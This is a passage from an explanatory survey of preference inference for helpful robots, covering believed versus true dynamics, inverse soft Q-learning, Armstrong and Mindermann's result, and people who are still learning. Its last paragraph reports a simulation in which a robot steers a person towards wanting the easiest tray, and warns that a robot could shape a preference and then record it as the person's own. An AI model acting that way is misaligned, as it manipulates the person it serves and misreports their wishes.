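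Even models that receive actions may not follow them accurately. In *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training*, Ye, He and colleagues (2025) generated Minecraft video from known keyboard and mouse actions, then used an action-inference model to recover those actions from the video. Rewarding the video models for correct recoveries improved their action-following scores by 5 to 10%. The same kind of action-inference model produced both the reward and the scores, but people also preferred the resulting videos. Because models can fail to follow actions, *Agentic World Modeling* treats sensitivity to interventions as a requirement separate from realistic prediction.

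Han and colleagues leave open whether MPAIL2 could start from a large pretrained world model and still learn from the robot's own actions. It would need to do so in a home, because a general model can learn how vases usually behave, but the robot can find out whether a particular vase is bronze only from evidence in the room.

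## When the person's own picture of the world is wrong

A person waters a plastic plant almost every morning. They may like the look of wet plastic, or they may think the plant is alive. A robot that knows the plant is plastic, and assumes the person knows it too, can only conclude that the person likes the look of wet plastic.

Most of the methods so far use a single P for both the person's expectations and the results of their actions. But three sets of dynamics can differ:

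- The true dynamics, P, determine what the person's actions do.
- The learner's model, P̂, is its estimate of P.
- The believed dynamics, P_B, determine what the person expects their actions to do, and therefore which actions they choose.

The probability of a recording then contains two different sets of dynamics:

p(τ|θ) = p(s_-T) × Π_t π_t(a_t|s_t,θ,P_B) P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

Suppose the person waters the plant on 88% of days, and the effort lowers their utility by 1. In the Boltzmann model, the log odds of watering are about 2, so the benefit of watering must be about 3. If the person knows that the plant is plastic, a wet plastic plant is worth 3 to them, and a helpful robot would keep it wet. If they think that each dry day has a 30% chance of killing the plant, a living plant is worth 10 to them, and a helpful robot would tell them the plant is plastic or suggest buying a real one.

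A more accurate model of the world can make the inference worse. If the robot also thought the plant was alive, it would correctly infer that the person wants a living plant. Once it touched a leaf and found plastic, it would switch to the wrong conclusion, unless it allowed for the person not knowing the plant was fake. To explain the person's choices, the learner needs an accurate estimate of P_B, the dynamics the person believes in. Learning more about the true dynamics, P, only helps if the person's beliefs are accurate.

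A learner that sees only one state needs both the dynamics the person believes in, P_B, and the true dynamics, P. In RLSP, the first three of the five calculations concern what the person expected, so they would use P_B. The last two trace which pasts could have produced the observed state, so they would combine the policy based on P_B with the true P.

### Choices as evidence about the world

If the person does know the true dynamics, their choices are also evidence about transitions that nobody has recorded, as with the loose stair that someone always steps over. To use this evidence, Herman and colleagues define the general problem with separate parameters for the reward, the believed dynamics and the true dynamics, and maximise

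Σ_τ Σ_t [ln π(a_t|s_t,θ,P_B) + ln P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)]

The first term rewards parameters that explain the choices, and the second rewards parameters that explain the outcomes. If P_B and P are the same, both terms help to determine them. The choices do so through the values. When a parameter φ of the dynamics changes, the value of an action changes by

∂Q(s,a)/∂φ = γ Σ_s' [∂P(s'|s,a)/∂φ] V(s') + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) E_a'[∂Q(s',a')/∂φ]

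The first sum is the effect of moving probability towards better or worse next states, and the second carries back the effect on later choices. If the person avoids an action with a high value under the current model, the gradient moves that action's outcomes towards less valuable states.

They tested this on a navigation task built from satellite images. On open ground, a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise slipped sideways. In forest, it succeeded only 30% of the time. The simulated walker's reward depended on reaching a goal and on the brightness of the ground, which favoured roads. Joint estimation predicted the walker's behaviour better than fitting the dynamics first and the reward afterwards, and needed far fewer recordings to do well. It also estimated the dynamics more accurately, and the advantage remained when the researchers applied both estimates to a different image.

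The test was favourable to the method in two ways. All forest squares shared the same dynamics, so the method had to learn only 45 transition parameters and two reward weights. In a flat, almost every object could need its own transition parameters. The walker's beliefs also matched the truth, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the person is mistaken.

Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, replace the Boltzmann model with firm limits. They usually assume a known reward and an expert who takes only near-optimal actions. In each recorded state, the learned dynamics must make every action the expert took better than every action they never took, by at least a margin ε. If the expert took several actions there, their values must be within ε of each other:

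Q(s,a) − Q(s,a') ≥ ε, if the expert took a but never a'

|Q(s,a) − Q(s,a'')| ≤ ε, if the expert took both a and a''

For example, suppose two treatments cost the same and the only reward is for recovery. If doctors always give the first, the learned dynamics must assign a higher probability to recovery after the first than after the second, even though the data contain no cases of the second.

The method can produce a single estimate, the dynamics closest to the recorded transitions among those that satisfy these limits. It can also produce a posterior over all the dynamics that satisfy them. Drawing samples and rejecting those outside the limits would reject nearly all of them, so the researchers use a sampler that moves through the space of possible dynamics and bounces off its boundaries. This sampler rejects between 20% and 60% of samples.

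They tested the method on a 25-square grid, on ten randomly generated worlds, and on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The table gives the percentage of states in which a plan made with the learned dynamics chose a near-optimal action. "New reward" means that the planner used the same dynamics to pursue a different goal:

| How the learner estimated the dynamics | Grid | Grid, new reward | Random worlds | Random worlds, new reward | Intensive care | Intensive care, new reward |
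|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting transitions | 37 | 39 | 43 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Likelihood of choices and transitions | 65 | 50 | 54 | 46 | 56 | 68 |
| Firm limits, single estimate | 65 | 51 | 76 | 50 | 100 | 97 |
| Firm limits, posterior | 78 | 64 | 75 | 38 | 100 | 90 |

The second row shows Herman and colleagues' approach with the reward supplied. On the grid, this approach took about two minutes, the single estimate with firm limits took a third of a second, and the posterior took four hours. Wide disagreement among the posterior's samples also indicated that a plan for a new reward would do badly.

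The perfect scores in intensive care are less impressive than they look. Nobody knows the true dynamics of these patients, and in every recorded state the limits force the planner to choose an action that the clinicians took.

An extension of the method also learns the reward, and on the grid it performed almost as well as when the true reward was given. But it started from a reward prior of 10 at the goal and zero everywhere else. This prior gave it the agent's goal, so it had to infer only the penalties along the way.

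All of these methods fail in the same way when the expert is wrong. If doctors avoid a useful drug because of an old superstition, the learner will conclude that the drug works badly. Similarly, if a person waters a plastic plant every day, a learner that knows the person wants a living plant would conclude that the plastic plant needs water.

### Learning beliefs from known goals

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that people often act sensibly on a false picture of the world. A driver who skids on ice, for example, may have braked at the right moment for a dry road. Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, uses a person's actions on tasks with known rewards to infer which dynamics would make those actions sensible. It then uses these dynamics as a model of what the person believes, to interpret their actions when the goal is unknown.

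For each known task i, with reward R_i, the method fits a set of action values Q_i. All the tasks share one set of believed dynamics P_B, because the person's picture of the world doesn't change with the goal. The learner looks for the values and dynamics that make the recorded actions most probable, subject to

Q_i(s,a) = Σ_s' P_B(s'|s,a) [R_i(s,a,s') + γV_i(s')]

for every task, state and action. In practice it allows small violations and penalises their squares. The next states that really followed the person's actions don't appear in the formula. They are evidence about P, and what the learner wants to know here is what the person expected.

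One known task is not enough. If the learner has only seen the person walking to the kitchen, it can explain every step by supposing that the person thinks any movement leads straight there. The same belief would make no sense of a walk to the bedroom, so further tasks rule it out. Reddy and colleagues also offer a prior for people who have merely confused their controls:

P_B(s'|s,a) = Σ_b P(s'|s,b) f(b|s,a)

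Here f is the probability that the person, when choosing action a, expected it to do what action b really does. This assumes the person expects only outcomes that some action could really bring about.

In the first simulations, the person moved around a seven-by-seven grid with the four direction buttons scrambled. The method's estimate of the person's beliefs became more accurate with more known tasks. The prior helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied from square to square. In a second simulation, the person steered an object as though it had no inertia, and kept overshooting the target. The method correctly recovered the person's false belief that pressing a key sets the object's speed, when it actually changes the speed.

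Reddy and colleagues then used the scrambled grid to infer unknown rewards. Standard IRL failed when they assumed the person knew what the buttons did, and succeeded when they used the learned beliefs instead. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues found that learning the right beliefs without known rewards was usually too difficult in practice.

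Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the known tasks. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and their actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower game. The researchers used this result to build a system that helped the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the system inferred where the player expected the craft to go and fired the thruster that would actually take it closest to that point.

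With this help, the players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also switched between actions 84 times a minute, up from 18.

This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly might also act as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The distinction matters for a robot designed to help, because correcting beliefs won't help someone whose only problem is slow reactions.

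### Trading belief against desire

A learner that doesn't know a person's goals can explain the same behaviour by changing what the person believes or what they want. In the earlier choice of routes to the door, a robot could find the penalty for a broken vase by measuring the chance of breaking it. If the person may be mistaken about that chance, measuring it is not enough, because they chose their route using their own estimate. The penalty is 4 if they think the vase breaks half the time, and 20 if they think it breaks one time in ten.

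We may not even be able to tell whether a person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. The person with the watering can may want the plant to live and think that water keeps it alive. Or they may want it to die, valuing its death at 10, and think that each watering has a 30% chance of drowning it. Both explanations predict watering on 88% of days.

Economists have the same difficulty. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which many researchers have read as a preference for fairness. Manski considers two kinds of proposer, one who wants as much money as possible and one who cares equally about both players' payoffs. With 12 dollars to divide, their best offers are:

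| What the proposer believes about the chance of acceptance | Wants the most money | Cares equally about both |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for everything | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six combinations lead to an even split, and two of those four involve a proposer who cares only about money.

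Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities, so P_B equals P. Manski says this assumption is often "implausible in the extreme", because people trying to learn these probabilities have the same patchy data as the researchers who study them. A student guessing how much a degree will add to their income has to solve a problem that labour economists still argue about. A wrong assumption about beliefs can also make a researcher miss a preference completely. If students ignore their own ability when they estimate the returns to education, a researcher who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about the returns.

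Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The learner knows the environment and the person's policy π perfectly, and has to find a planner and a reward for which p(R) = π. For any reward, some planner fits. For example, a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π is compatible with every R.

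One would normally dismiss such explanations as contrived and prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any compatible pair can be used to compute π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three absurd pairs take only a few extra lines once the program has π:

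- The person wants nothing and simply follows π.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever π does in each state, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever π does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible account of a person needs much more detail than an absurd one, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd accounts.

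It also can't separate a sensible explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite of everything and plans so badly that they always get the opposite of what they want. The second explanation is about as simple as the first and predicts the same behaviour in every environment, so watching the person elsewhere doesn't help either. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. This is harmless when a theory is only used for prediction, but not when a robot acts on the inferred preference.

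Program length depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, rather than prove, that sensible explanations are complex, and they support this with evidence about human judgement. Their planner can be any function, whereas a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice and allows mistakes only in the believed dynamics has far fewer possible explanations. As the watering example shows, these can still include opposite preferences.

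Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour or a likely preference, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. For example, nobody watching the person with the watering can would seriously suspect them of trying to kill the plant.

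### Ways to tell belief from desire

Giving the person a known task is one way to make such an assumption. If the person agrees to fetch a glass from the cupboard, the learner can treat getting the glass as the goal and use the route as evidence of the person's beliefs. This works as long as the person has no other purpose that affects the route. Someone who took a longer route to avoid waking a child would appear to believe that the shorter one was blocked.

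It is often simpler to ask people what they believe. Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly asked survey respondents for probabilities, such as the chance of losing their job, or for the return they expect from shares. Manski argues that such answers can replace or test assumptions about what people expect. If the person at the door says that the vase would fall one time in ten, the robot can infer that they mind a breakage by 20. Asking whether the plant is alive would settle most of the doubt about the watering. People may not have an exact probability in mind, so Manski suggests letting them give a range.

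Watching the person in several environments helps only if they know how the environments differ. Take the earlier person who gets a reward of −10 if the vase falls and 0 if it stays up. Squeezing past the steady table, where the vase falls 10% of the time, is worth −1 to them. If they don't notice that a second table is wobbly, they behave there as if squeezing past were still worth −1. A learner that assumes they know the vase now falls half the time has to solve two equations:

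0.1 × (reward if it falls) + 0.9 × (reward if it stays up) = −1

0.5 × (reward if it falls) + 0.5 × (reward if it stays up) = −1

The only solution is −1 for both outcomes. With perfect data from two environments, the learner would conclude that the person dislikes squeezing past tables and doesn't care about vases.

A robot can avoid some of these mistakes by tracking what the person has had a chance to see. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg et al., 2026) presents a system that does this for the positions of objects. In a simulated test, a person comes home to find that most things have moved, and a robot follows the person from room to room. The robot keeps one map of where things are and another that estimates where the person believes they are. It updates the second map only with objects that would have been in the person's view.

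The estimated beliefs were wrong by an average of about 0.36 metres per object, and the simulator's own inaccuracies caused more than a third of the error. The simulated person noticed everything in view, which real people don't. Kolb and colleagues infer only beliefs, but their second map could prevent errors in a system that also infers preferences. If the person opens an empty drawer, a robot with such a map could infer that they are looking for the scissors that used to be there. Beliefs about dynamics are harder to track, because the person can see a vase without learning how easily it falls.

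### People who are still learning

Someone who has just moved into a flat doesn't yet know which tap runs hot or which stair is loose. Their behaviour changes as they find out, so no single P_B fits all of it. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs are fixed, which is more reasonable for someone with practice.

Mistaking a beginner for an expert can badly distort the inference. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who learned the value of their actions by trial and error on a five-by-five grid. An algorithm then had to identify the true reward from 25 candidates. When it wrongly assumed the people were already experts, it gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4% chance of a random guess, even after 181 recordings. The early recordings caused the most error, which supports the common practice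 of letting people rehearse before recording starts.

Getting the details of the learning process wrong did less damage. One setting, between 0 and 1, controls how far the simulated person relies on the rewards they actually received rather than on their own estimates of what comes next. When its true value was 0.5, the learner gave the correct reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

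A beginner's choices can even reveal more about their preferences than an expert's. In one example, two actions each lead to an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert knows that the choice makes no difference, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer. A beginner who tries the first action and gets an apple will tend to repeat it if they prefer apples and switch if they prefer bananas.

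Giles and Chan also tested four rewards that differed only by potential shaping, which no amount of settled behaviour can distinguish. When the person was a beginner whose choices were not too random, the algorithm identified the correct reward with certainty. This requires knowing roughly how the person learns and what they have experienced. In the ordinary grid, experts were more informative when choices were reliable, and beginners only when choices were quite random. All the people in these tests were simulated, and real people may not learn by the same rules.

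In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) train a neural network to predict how a person's beliefs change after each observation, rather than choosing a rule in advance. They train it by finding the belief changes that best explain the person's actions. To make the calculation manageable, they approximate the physical dynamics as linear and the reward as quadratic.

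They fitted the network to 12 people who were learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures and had to discover that it drifted in one direction. In a second study with 10 people, the robot used the network to teach, exaggerating the drift at first so that people would notice it. Their movements became significantly closer to optimal than when they practised alone. The operators had a set path to follow, so once again the goal was known and only their beliefs had to be inferred.

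In simulations, Tian and colleagues applied the same method to people whose goals could change. The robot knew that only one of three trays had room, and it used its share of the control to steer the person towards wanting that tray. Nobody had instructed it to change the person's mind, but doing so early saved effort later. A robot that is still inferring a person's preferences could likewise lead the person towards a preference that is easy to satisfy and then record it as theirs.
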